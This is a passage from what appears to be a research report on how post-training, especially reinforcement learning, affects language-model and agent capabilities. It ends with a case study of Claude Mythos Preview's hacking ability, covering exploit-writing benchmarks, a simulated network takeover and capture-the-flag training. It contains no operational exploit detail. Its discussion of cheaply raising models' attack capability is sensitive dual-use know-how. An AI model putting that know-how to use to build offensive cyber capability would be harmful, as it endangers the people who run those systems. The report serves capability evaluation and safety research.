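The base models already ran tests in most sessions. They were much worse at acting on a failed test and at finishing the job, and these behaviours differ most between the versions. In a dangerous task, this could determine whether an agent gives up after probing a network or keeps going until it gets in.

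The two base models also failed in different ways. In a sample of 300 sessions each, the Qwen model produced a patch more often, but only 43.6% of its patches were correct, compared with 63.3% of MiMo's. MiMo tended to keep exploring without ever making an edit. This may help explain why MiMo gained more from post-training, which almost eliminated its empty patches.

Qin and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive because the two versions were tested differently. The base models were given the three opening steps, the plain-text layout and the reminders, while the post-trained models ran in the original agent software. The opening steps raise the base scores, and an unfamiliar way of ending a session could lower the count of explicit submissions. The table also can't separate the effects of RL from those of the fine-tuning that usually comes before it.

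The light fine-tuning experiment allows a somewhat fairer comparison for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, because both models ran in the same kind of agent software. The lightly fine-tuned model solved 37.47% and the released model 49.40%. The remaining 12 points must come from whatever else Alibaba did in post-training, which may have included much more fine-tuning as well as RL.

The two models differ further when their base models get eight attempts at each task. Qwen's base model solved 56.20% of tasks at least once, more than its post-trained version solved in a single attempt. MiMo's base model reached 59.40%, well short of the 74.00% that its post-trained version solved in a single attempt. Qwen's gain could therefore come entirely from more reliably solving tasks that its base model already solves sometimes, but MiMo's must include tasks that its base model solves less than once in eight attempts,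 or not at all.

### Where the trajectories come from

The skill a model has before its own RL may still come partly from earlier models' RL, because developers often take mid-training trajectories from models that have already been through post-training. Su and colleagues reused trajectories discarded during earlier rounds of post-training, along with search results that agents had collected during RL. To make new training text from an old trajectory, they had a language model suggest alternative actions at each step. They then shuffled these with the original action and wrote out which option the agent had chosen, what followed, and whether the final answer was right.

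The Tongyi team describes a "data flywheel", in which an agent that has finished one round of mid-training, fine-tuning and RL writes training data for the next. In the second round, a base model learns by plain next-token prediction from behaviour that RL shaped in the first. Testing the new model before and after mid-training would correctly show that it gained the skill at that stage, but would not show where the behaviour was first learned.

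Developers have other sources too. Lu and colleagues ran agents on real and artificial bugs in isolated copies of software projects. They kept both successful and failed attempts, but cut each failure off soon after its first important edit or test. *REDSearcher* avoids the cost of live web searches by having a language model invent tools and simulate their replies, and by running long searches on a local copy of Wikipedia and other pages. In both cases a language model still chooses the actions, so what the new model learns depends on how developers trained the old one. A later section covers what models pass on through their outputs in general.

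Some stages called "mid-training" use RL themselves. *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) let a program explore a simulated household at random, then rewarded a model for reaching the situations the program had found. The training used no teacher-written examples or human-written tasks. A model with 4 billion weights improved from 33.5% to 44.9% on household tasks it had not trained on, but got slightly worse at a set of simulated science experiments.

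The four stages in Qin and colleagues' table therefore show when the skill appears in one model's training, but not whether a base model could have acquired it without any RL, either in its own training or in that of the models that generated its data. To test that, a developer would have to mid-train one copy of a base model on trajectories from people, or from models that had never had RL, and another on the same quantity from RL-trained agents, then run both through ASAP. Few people record their work command by command on anything like the scale of 200 billion tokens, so the first copy would probably have to train on far less data.

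## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or make existing ones reliable?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can create abilities or make existing ones more reliable, depending on what the model could already do. If a base model occasionally solves a task, RL mostly makes it succeed more often. RL can also teach a model to combine skills it had only used separately, but usually only if some complete solutions appear during training. There is little evidence that RL teaches skills the model lacks entirely.

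The answer affects how developers can test for dangerous capabilities. If RL only made existing abilities reliable, a developer could in principle find everything an RL-trained model will be able to do by sampling the base model enough times. If RL also creates abilities, that test will miss some of them.

### The case for amplification

The best-known evidence for amplification comes from Yue and colleagues, who compared models before and after RL, giving them up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, mostly on mathematics but also on programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the models without RL overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

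The table follows one RL run on competition mathematics, starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Scores are percentages.

| RL updates | Training problems: one attempt | Training problems: any of 256 | New problems: one attempt | New problems: any of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

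The model became four times as reliable on the training problems, but the number it could solve at all fell slightly. On new problems, the last 300 updates raised its score by 3.2 points when it had one attempt at each problem and lowered it by 4.4 points when it had 256 attempts.

RL can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering its average chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Suppose RL raises the success rate on one problem from 5% to 60% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.05%. The average for a single attempt rises from 3.5% to about 30%. The average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to about 56%, because the model now usually fails every attempt at the second problem.

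Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems each model solved. On a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and the RL-trained model 19, all of them among the 23. In a block of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, of which the starting model had solved 19. They then asked how surprising the RL-trained model's answers were to the base model, using perplexity. For a response of T tokens this is

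PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log P(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ),

so a low value means that the model would have been likely to write the response itself. The RL-trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, about the same as the responses the base model was most inclined to write. This check covered only two problems, with 16 responses each, and is much weaker evidence than the scores.

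Their explanation is that the space of possible responses is far too large to explore blindly, so RL relies on the kinds of responses the base model already tends to produce to find anything that earns a reward. Other responses are usually nonsense, so training discourages them. Changing the algorithm didn't help much, as six versions of RL all ended more than 40 points short of what the base model could solve in 256 attempts. Sampling the RL-trained model more randomly didn't restore its lost range either, although allowing 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped a little.

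Nobody outside Alibaba knows what data the Qwen models were pretrained on, which is a weakness of these experiments. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion weights, on public mathematical text. The text included three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable style of answer: short Python programs, a different style of code, and ordinary prose. After pretraining, the models mixed the styles. The researchers then applied RL on school mathematics problems and counted how often each style appeared.

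Within one pass through the RL problems, the smaller model was writing almost everything in a single style, usually the short programs. Its single-attempt accuracy rose most during this switch, while its accuracy with 64 attempts eventually fell slightly. The style that dominated after RL was usually the one that had been most accurate before it, even if another had been more common. In one model, the short programs made up 28% of the answers before RL and the other code style 62%, but the short programs still became dominant. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the other code style in pretraining, that style became dominant instead, and the model was less accurate after RL. The billion-weight models tended to end up writing prose.

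The same RL can therefore have different results depending on the model's pretraining data. Repeating the short programs more often in pretraining also increased the later gain from RL. Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the base model preserved the model's range, whereas Yue and colleagues found that adding such a penalty reduced it.

### The case for creation

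Mathematics may be a poor place to look for new abilities, because base models have already read so much of it. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that change one string of letters into another. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter, applying f and then g turns "abc" into "cba" and then "cbaa". They first trained the model on each function separately, through next-token prediction, and then used RL to reward correct answers to problems that required two functions in a row.

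After RL, the model could solve combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different kind of task without RL on combinations in that task, as long as the model already knew the task's individual operations. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that base models given many attempts catch up with RL-trained models only on tasks where the base models were already good, which leaves little for RL to add.

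What the model practised during RL mattered a great deal. When Yuan and colleagues applied RL to single functions only, the model became excellent at those but still failed to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly reports that models trained with RL on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed at problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that RL on combined tasks also improves the individual skills. The paper compares combining skills to an agent's use of software tools, where making a single call is easy but using its result to choose the next call is hard.

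*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes one exception, in which a model with 4 billion weights was trained separately on six kinds of programming problem, each about simulating moving objects or boxes. Its success rate jumped after about 200 updates, and it could then solve problems that mixed the skills. The paper suggests that skills were easier to combine here than in mathematics because a program can join two pieces of code, while a mathematical solution may need a new idea to connect its parts.

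A base model might also have already been able to solve the combinations, but only very rarely. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tests this in an artificial language of symbols with simple rewriting rules, where the researchers knew everything in the pretraining data. After RL that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts helped at first and then stopped helping. Because the pretrained model did occasionally solve the new problems, the result doesn't rule out amplification in the strictest sense, but it does meet Li and Liu's practical test, which is based on what a model can reach within a finite budget.

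### An experiment that produces both results

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to explain why the two sides kept getting different answers. They trained models with 100 million weights entirely on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what each stage had taught. Each problem starts as a graph of quantities that depend on one another, which a template turns into a story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. A problem's difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it. A solution counts as correct only if every intermediate step and the final answer match the graph, which excludes lucky guesses.

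After pretraining on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, the model could solve nearly all problems in that range within 128 attempts. It sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. The researchers then did four separate RL runs from this model, each with 200,000 samples, on problems with 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

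On problems within the pretraining range, all four versions raised the single-attempt score but not the 128-attempt score, which matches Yue and colleagues' result. On harder problems, training with RL on 11 to 14 operations consistently raised the 128-attempt score, even for problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. The benefit disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or far too hard.

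Zhang and colleagues report their largest gain as "+42%" but don't say whether they mean percentage points. They probably do, because the base model scored close to zero on the hardest problems, and a relative gain of 42% on such a low score would be too small to notice.

The experiment explains the earlier disagreement fairly well. Yue and colleagues mostly tested tasks that pretraining had covered heavily, while Yuan and colleagues tested combinations that it had not covered at all. The experiment also suggests how RL could go further than it would in any single run. The researchers recommend choosing problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves when given many, and choosing again as it improves. Problems that were once out of reach would then become usable for training. Sampling the original base model would give little indication of what the model could do by the end of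 this process.

#### How much prior exposure RL needs

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether RL could extend a skill to an unfamiliar setting. They pretrained models on problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting, A, but only on the simplest problems, with two operations, in another setting, B. They varied the share of setting B problems in the pretraining data. They then trained the models with RL on equal shares of problems from both settings, at all difficulties.

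RL failed to carry the skill over to B when the model had no exposure or 0.1% exposure to B in pretraining. It succeeded with 1% exposure, even on problems with 20 operations, and the researchers report gains of up to 60% with 128 attempts. The model had learned long chains of reasoning in A and seems to have needed only the basic vocabulary and relationships of B.

To test whether the model simply reused solutions from A, the researchers compared the structure of its correct solutions in B with those in A. On easier problems, the structures were very similar. On problems with more than 10 operations, the model produced more structures that differed from the ones in A, especially if it had seen enough of B in pretraining.

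The 1% figure would matter for data filtering if it held for real subjects, but it is hard to apply. One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, which is 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. All the models had the same amount of pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether a subject's share of the data or its number of tokens matters. A filter could easily bring a subject below one of these limits but not the other.

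#### Dividing the budget with mid-training

Zhang and colleagues also compared different ways to spend a fixed amount of compute on mid-training and RL, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. They converted RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens with

T ≈ (5/3) · N · r · L,

where N is the number of RL problems, r is the number of attempts at each (6), and L is the length of an attempt (2,048 tokens). One RL problem thus costs about as much as 20,000 tokens of mid-training.

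For problems with 11 to 14 operations, spending all or most of the budget on mid-training worked best, and the highest single-attempt score came from giving RL only 20%. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, giving RL most of the budget after a smaller amount of mid-training worked better. A combination of the two beat RL alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems, again with no unit specified. Mid-training seems to have given the model examples of moderately long solutions, which RL then extended.

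Rewarding only the final answer also lets the model earn the reward with invalid reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct intermediate steps as well, single-attempt scores on the hardest problems rose by 4–5%.

### Parts without a complete solution

A model may have every skill that a task requires and still gain nothing from RL. Qu measures two things before RL to predict when this will happen. Full-solution support is the extent to which the model already produces complete, correct solutions within a feasible number of attempts, which pass@k estimates. Primitive coverage is the extent to which it can carry out each component skill, or primitive, on its own. For a problem x, this is

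c(x) = minⱼ qⱼ(x),

where qⱼ is the probability that the model carries out step j correctly when told which step to do and given the right starting point. Qu takes the minimum because one unreliable step can ruin the whole solution. The two measures define three regimes.

| Regime | Complete solutions | Primitives | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Found within a feasible number of attempts | Reliable | Ordinary RL |
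| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Reliable | RL if some attempts succeed; otherwise examples of combinations, easier problems first, or rewards for partial progress |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | At least one is missing | Mid-training, fine-tuning or distillation to supply what is missing |

If a model solves a task but seems to lack the primitives, Qu treats that as a sign that the measurement is wrong. The model may be using a different method or have memorised the answers.

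In Qu's experiments with five-digit strings, the operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens digit. Applying F and then G to 48210 gives 82104 and then 12104. Besides the three models described earlier, which had learned F and G separately, Qu trained versions on F alone, and gave some versions 100 or 300 examples that combined F and G. All the models then went through the same RL, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows the percentage of new combined problems that each model solved in one attempt, before and after RL.

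| Fine-tuning before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

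All three models in the fourth row had mastered F and G, but RL improved only Gemma, which had occasionally solved a training problem beforehand. A hundred examples of combinations were enough to make RL work for the other two. RL also widened the range of problems that some models could solve. The Qwen2.5 model in the last row solved 53.3% of problems within 64 attempts before RL and 97.1% afterwards.

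Rare successes matter because this kind of RL learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. In a group of 8, the chance of at least one success is 57% if the model succeeds 10% of the time and 7.7% if it succeeds 1% of the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is only 0.08%, or about one group in 1,250.

Two other projects fit this explanation. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of small arithmetic problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. When fine-tuning included some two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without them, RL produced no improvement, even though the model could do each part. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' model already produced a few complete solutions by chance. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*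 (2026), models stayed below 3% on chains of four string operations with RL alone. After initial training on combinations, models scored about 40% or 48%, depending on the set of operations, and RL raised these scores to about 50% and 61%, with half the token budget of the failed runs.

Qu's results are less clear about the value of measuring primitives. The models that learned F alone and then saw 300 combinations could use G within a complete solution, but almost always failed when asked to perform G alone. An evaluator who tested the two skills separately would have concluded that G was missing. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that primitive coverage adds any predictive power beyond full-solution support. Real tasks would be harder to split into primitives than the ones in these experiments, because most can be solved in several ways.

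### Agents

In nearly all of the experiments above, the model writes an answer without any outside information, whereas an agent gets new information as it works. Yue and colleagues suggested that this might let RL go beyond the base model, but did not test it. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* by extending pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows up to T rounds of interaction with the environment. With T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k.

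The second number matters because more attempts can't always replace more steps. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent that doesn't know who the director is must search for the film and then for the person. An agent limited to one search per attempt will fail however many times it tries, unless it guesses correctly.

For a given T, a model's capability boundary is the set of problems it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. RL expands the boundary if the trained model can solve a problem that the original model can't. It improves efficiency if both can solve the problem but the trained model does so more often. Zhai and colleagues approximated unlimited attempts with 64.

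They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had some post-training, and gave it a search tool covering ten paragraphs per question. They trained one copy with RL on 200 questions and fine-tuned another on expert solutions to the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved at least once, with up to five rounds of search.

| Type of problem | Before | Fine-tuned | RL | Gained through RL | Lost through RL |
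|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparisons, needing two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| "Bridge" questions, where the second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the bridge questions, the RL-trained model did slightly worse with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but better after about four, and its lead kept growing up to 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what agents can do on tasks with dependent steps.

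The numbers are too small to support this firmly. If RL had no real effect and each changed problem was equally likely to be gained or lost, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. Combining both kinds of search question gives ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. However, the gains and losses were identical for the two kinds, so they don't show that dependent steps made the difference. The original model may also have been able to solve some of the gained problems with more than 64 attempts.

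The comparison with fine-tuning is stronger. The RL-trained model solved nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned model never solved, while the fine-tuned model solved only one that the RL-trained model never did. Fine-tuning seems to have narrowed the model's behaviour. In 64 attempts at a question, the fine-tuned model used about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the RL-trained one.

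The RL-trained agent and the original model both stopped benefiting from further searching after two rounds, so RL did not teach the agent to search for longer. The agent's searches were fairly typical of the original model, but what it wrote about the results was less so. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL had reweighted strategies the original model already used, and so they describe the same change as both reweighting and an expansion.

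#### KARL

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) reports a much larger effect in an agent that answers questions by searching collections of documents. The developers started from the open model GLM 4.5 Air and trained one version to write reports from biomedical abstracts, where the evidence is scattered over many papers. Over three rounds of RL, its score on this task rose from 66.0 to 85.0. It also improved on other kinds of search, such as listing every item that meets a condition (from 45.9 to 50.8).

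To test whether RL had only made the model more consistent, the developers gave the original and trained models k attempts at each question, took the best score, and averaged it over the questions. After three rounds, one attempt by the trained model was as good as the best of eight by the original, and its best of two exceeded the original's best of sixteen. If RL had only made the model produce its good answers more often, the original should have caught up as the number of attempts grew.

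The developers take this to mean that the trained model solves in two attempts problems that the original can't solve in sixteen. The averages don't quite show that. Reports earn partial credit, so the gain could come from somewhat better reports on questions both models could answer. Sixteen attempts is also few, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds.

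A second version of *KARL*, trained to find facts that satisfy several conditions at once, gives more direct evidence. The developers trained it only on questions that the original answered correctly in some of 16 attempts, much as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Of the questions that the original had failed all 16 times, none of which were in the RL data, the trained model answered 37.2% correctly at least once. Part of this gain is probably chance, since a model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time. Sampling the original another 16 times on the same questions would have shown how much of the gain was chance.

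*KARL* also shows that most of its agent's gain in accuracy from RL came from better summaries. When a session becomes too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary, and RL trained both this step and the searching. The developers tested the two steps separately by using the original model for one and the trained model for the other. Accuracy was 44% with the original model in both roles, 46% with the trained model only searching, 54% with the trained model only summarising, and 57% with the trained model in both roles.

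#### Why interaction may matter

In an agent's session, the model controls only part of what happens. The probability of a session τ is

P(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is everything the agent has seen so far, aₜ is its next action, π is the model's probability of choosing that action, and oₜ is what the environment returns. RL changes only π. But a better choice early on brings in information that the model would not otherwise have had, and every later choice depends on that information.

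Small improvements in each decision also multiply over a long task. Suppose a task needs ten correct decisions in a row, and the model makes each one correctly half the time. It completes the task in about 0.1% of attempts and has a 6% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If RL raises the success rate for each decision to 80%, the model completes the task in about 11% of attempts and almost certainly succeeds at least once in 64. The task becomes practical even though RL has only made each decision more reliable. This may be why Zhai and colleagues found both reweighting and expansion. If a base model failed 64 times at a long task, such as breaking into a network, that would therefore be poor evidence that RL can't make it succeed.

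The same arithmetic applies to long chains of reasoning without tools. Interaction adds feedback, such as an error message that shows which step went wrong, and information from outside the model's weights. None of these experiments separates the effect of feedback from the effect of having many steps. Training two copies of a model on the same long tasks, with the environment's responses hidden from one, could separate the two effects.

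### How far the reconciliation goes

The results are compatible if RL needs occasional success to learn from. When the base model usually succeeds within a few hundred attempts, RL mainly makes success more frequent and may narrow the model's range. When success is rare but possible, RL can teach the model longer combinations of skills, which it can apply to problems the base model almost never solved. When the model never succeeds, RL has nothing to reward, so the developer must first provide examples, easier problems or missing knowledge.

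There is less evidence that RL can lead a model to a completely new kind of solution. *OMEGA* found that accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a different strategy from the one practised. The model in *RL Grokking Recipe* could combine its simulations but could not handle qualitatively new kinds of motion. Both papers are from 2025, and the second used a model with 4 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the limits of current frontier models.

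The wider explanation calls for the same caution. Most of the controlled evidence comes from models with 100 million to a few billion weights, trained on artificial tasks with known parts and automatically checked answers. *KARL* used a larger model and more realistic tasks, but its developers did not control what the model had already learned. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

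The explanation is also hard to apply to a frontier model in advance. Zhang and colleagues knew exactly which problems lay just beyond pretraining because they had written all the data. Nobody knows which combinations of skills a frontier model has already seen in a corpus of trillions of tokens. A developer can estimate this by sampling the base model on the task, but sampling can miss rare successes, as it did with Gemma.

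## Where did the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview come from?

Nobody outside Anthropic knows which part of training made Claude Mythos Preview so good at hacking. Anthropic attributes the ability to general improvements in the model. An outside researcher suspects that the company trained it directly on security tasks. The public test results fit either explanation, and neither explanation establishes the stage at which the ability arose.

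Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, largely because of the model's hacking ability.

### The size of the jump

The best-known result comes from a test on version 147 of the Firefox browser. The test measured how often a model could write a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to make software do something unauthorised. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found a set of flaws in the browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and got partway in 29 more attempts.

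According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the test had 250 attempts, so Mythos Preview's 181 successes amount to a rate of 72.4%. Nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, so the total reflects how reliably the model could exploit flaws in Firefox, not how many it had found. The test also left out some of the browser's defences. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

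The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on a simulated attack on a company network. The exercise has 32 steps, from initial exploration to full takeover of the network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result applies only to weakly defended systems.

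Two harder benchmarks appeared within weeks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that on ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, while Opus 4.6 did so in 15. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases, and no other model using the same agent software did so in any.

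The most useful outside review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws.

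The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker, so any explanation mainly has to account for a jump in writing exploits. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. In curl, a heavily checked networking program, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

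### Anthropic's explanation

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Claude Mythos Preview to have its hacking abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". In their view, the improvements that made the model better at fixing security flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

This is the only public statement from people who know how Anthropic trained the model, so it carries considerable weight, but it is vague. Training a model to write exploits would clearly count as explicit training. It is less clear whether rewarding it for finding bugs, repairing security flaws or solving hacking puzzles would. The statement also doesn't specify which stage produced the general improvements. Better coding and autonomy could come from a larger pretraining run, from agent trajectories in mid-training,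 or from RL on software tasks.

The system card adds little about the training stages. It says the model was trained on a mixture of public web text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and then underwent "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". In discussing whether AI had sped up the company's research, Anthropic attributes the model's unusually large overall gains to specific advances by human researchers. It gave outside reviewers more detail but kept the advances secret from the public, so readers can't tell which stages they improved.

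### Millidge's hypothesis

Beren Millidge, who works on training language models, proposed a different explanation in a blog post soon after the announcement. Millidge suspects that most of the improvement came from RL in post-training and that Mythos Preview was the first model to go through serious RL on cyberattack and defence tasks. Millidge calls the post highly speculative and says it uses no inside information. Millidge believed that Anthropic had never explicitly stated where the abilities came from, and the post does not address the statement by Carlini and colleagues.

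Millidge argues that hacking suits RL well because free software provides an enormous variety of targets, and a program can check whether an attack worked far more easily than it can invent one. Anthropic already had the isolated test environments it used to train coding agents, and it could turn hacking exercises from years of safety testing into training tasks. Millidge also argues that sudden improvement in one narrow skill usually comes from targeted training, because a larger pretraining run tends to bring modest gains across many subjects. In Millidge's reading, Mythos Preview improved enormously in hacking, substantially in coding and less in most other areas.

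Even if this hypothesis is right, the model's existing coding skill matters a great deal. Millidge thinks it let the model succeed at some attacks from the start, which gave RL something to reward. That fits the experiments on artificial tasks, where RL usually failed if the model never succeeded at the start. A model about as capable as Opus 4.6, which wrote a working Firefox exploit in somewhat under 1% of attempts, could have begun to learn this way.

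### The pattern of scores

If targeted training caused the jump, hacking scores should have risen much more than scores in unrelated subjects, whereas general improvement should have produced large gains in those subjects too. The table compares the two models on several tests. The last column shows how much the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) grew, because point differences can mislead: a model that already scores 91% has little room to improve. Partial scores count as success rates.

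| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox exploits | under 1% | 72.4% | over 250 |
| ExploitGym: exploiting known flaws | 1.7% | 17.5% | 12 |
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws from a description | 67% | 83% | 2.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro: repairing software | 53.4% | 77.8% | 3.1 |
| USAMO 2026: mathematical proofs | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55 |
| GraphWalks: tracing links through very long inputs | 38.7% | 80.0% | 6.3 |
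| CharXiv: reading scientific charts, without tools | 61.5% | 86.1% | 3.9 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.3% | 94.5% | 1.6 |

Writing exploits does stand out, but the gains were not confined to hacking and coding. The second-largest increase was in mathematical proofs, from an olympiad held after Anthropic had finished collecting training data. Reading charts improved slightly more than repairing software did, and reproducing known flaws improved less than either. (CyberGym may understate the gain, since Epoch AI suspects that the best models have nearly reached its ceiling.)

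Millidge compared Mythos Preview with the best existing models from any developer, which makes the pattern look narrower. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2% on the mathematical proofs, so Anthropic was mostly catching up there, but on SWE-bench Pro Mythos Preview was 20 points ahead of GPT-5.4. GraphWalks is still an exception, because GPT-5.4 scored only 21.4% on it. Millidge suggests that Anthropic had trained on similar artificial tasks. That is possible, but if every large gain counts as a sign of targeted training, the scores can't be used to test the hypothesis.

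The size of the Firefox jump is also weaker evidence than it looks, because writing an exploit takes many steps, and improvements at each step multiply. If an exploit takes ten steps and a model fails at each one 37% of the time, it will succeed in about 1% of attempts. Cutting the failure rate at each step by two thirds, to 12.3%, raises the success rate to about 27%. Mythos Preview's failure rate on SWE-bench Verified fell by about the same proportion, from 19.2% to 6.1%. General improvement of this size could explain much of a sudden jump in exploits, though the 27% in this example is still well below Mythos Preview's 72.4%.

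AISI's exercise shows the same effect in real results. The average number of completed steps rose by about a third, while complete takeovers in ten attempts went from none to three.

### Other developers

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish AISI's 32-step exercise. It did so in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Today, and scored higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks. Epoch AI later put GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead of the trend, less than half Mythos Preview's lead. These results differ partly because many early comparisons used a weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

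Two leading developers reached a similar level of hacking ability within weeks, as one would expect if that ability comes with general progress. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* attributes this view of a broader trend to AISI. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says more cautiously that further increases could follow quickly if hacking ability is a by-product of better autonomy, reasoning and coding.

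The speed of the catch-up doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI could have trained GPT-5.5 on security tasks, and Millidge also expected other developers to catch up. A better test would be whether an older open model can reach the same level through security training alone. Millidge predicts that existing open base models could do this, probably within a year, because what developers lack is good training environments and example solutions, not an enormous base model. If open models reach this level only after improving just as much at everything else, that would support Anthropic's explanation. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available 6 to 12 months after May 2026, but their forecast doesn't depend on how developers train them.

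By December 2026, Mythos Preview was no longer the strongest model at hacking. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5, released that June, had done modestly better on security benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

### What a little security training can do

Two open experiments by researchers at Amazon and Monash University show that targeted training can raise hacking scores cheaply. Both used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text.

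The first, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), built working copies of 658 past challenges and had two open models attempt them. It kept 486 successful trajectories, covering 274 challenges, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models on them. The second, *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used solutions that human players had published instead of working challenges. One language model played the hacker while another imitated the computer's replies, which produced 9,464 trajectories. The table shows the percentage of 323 separate test challenges that each model solved on one attempt.

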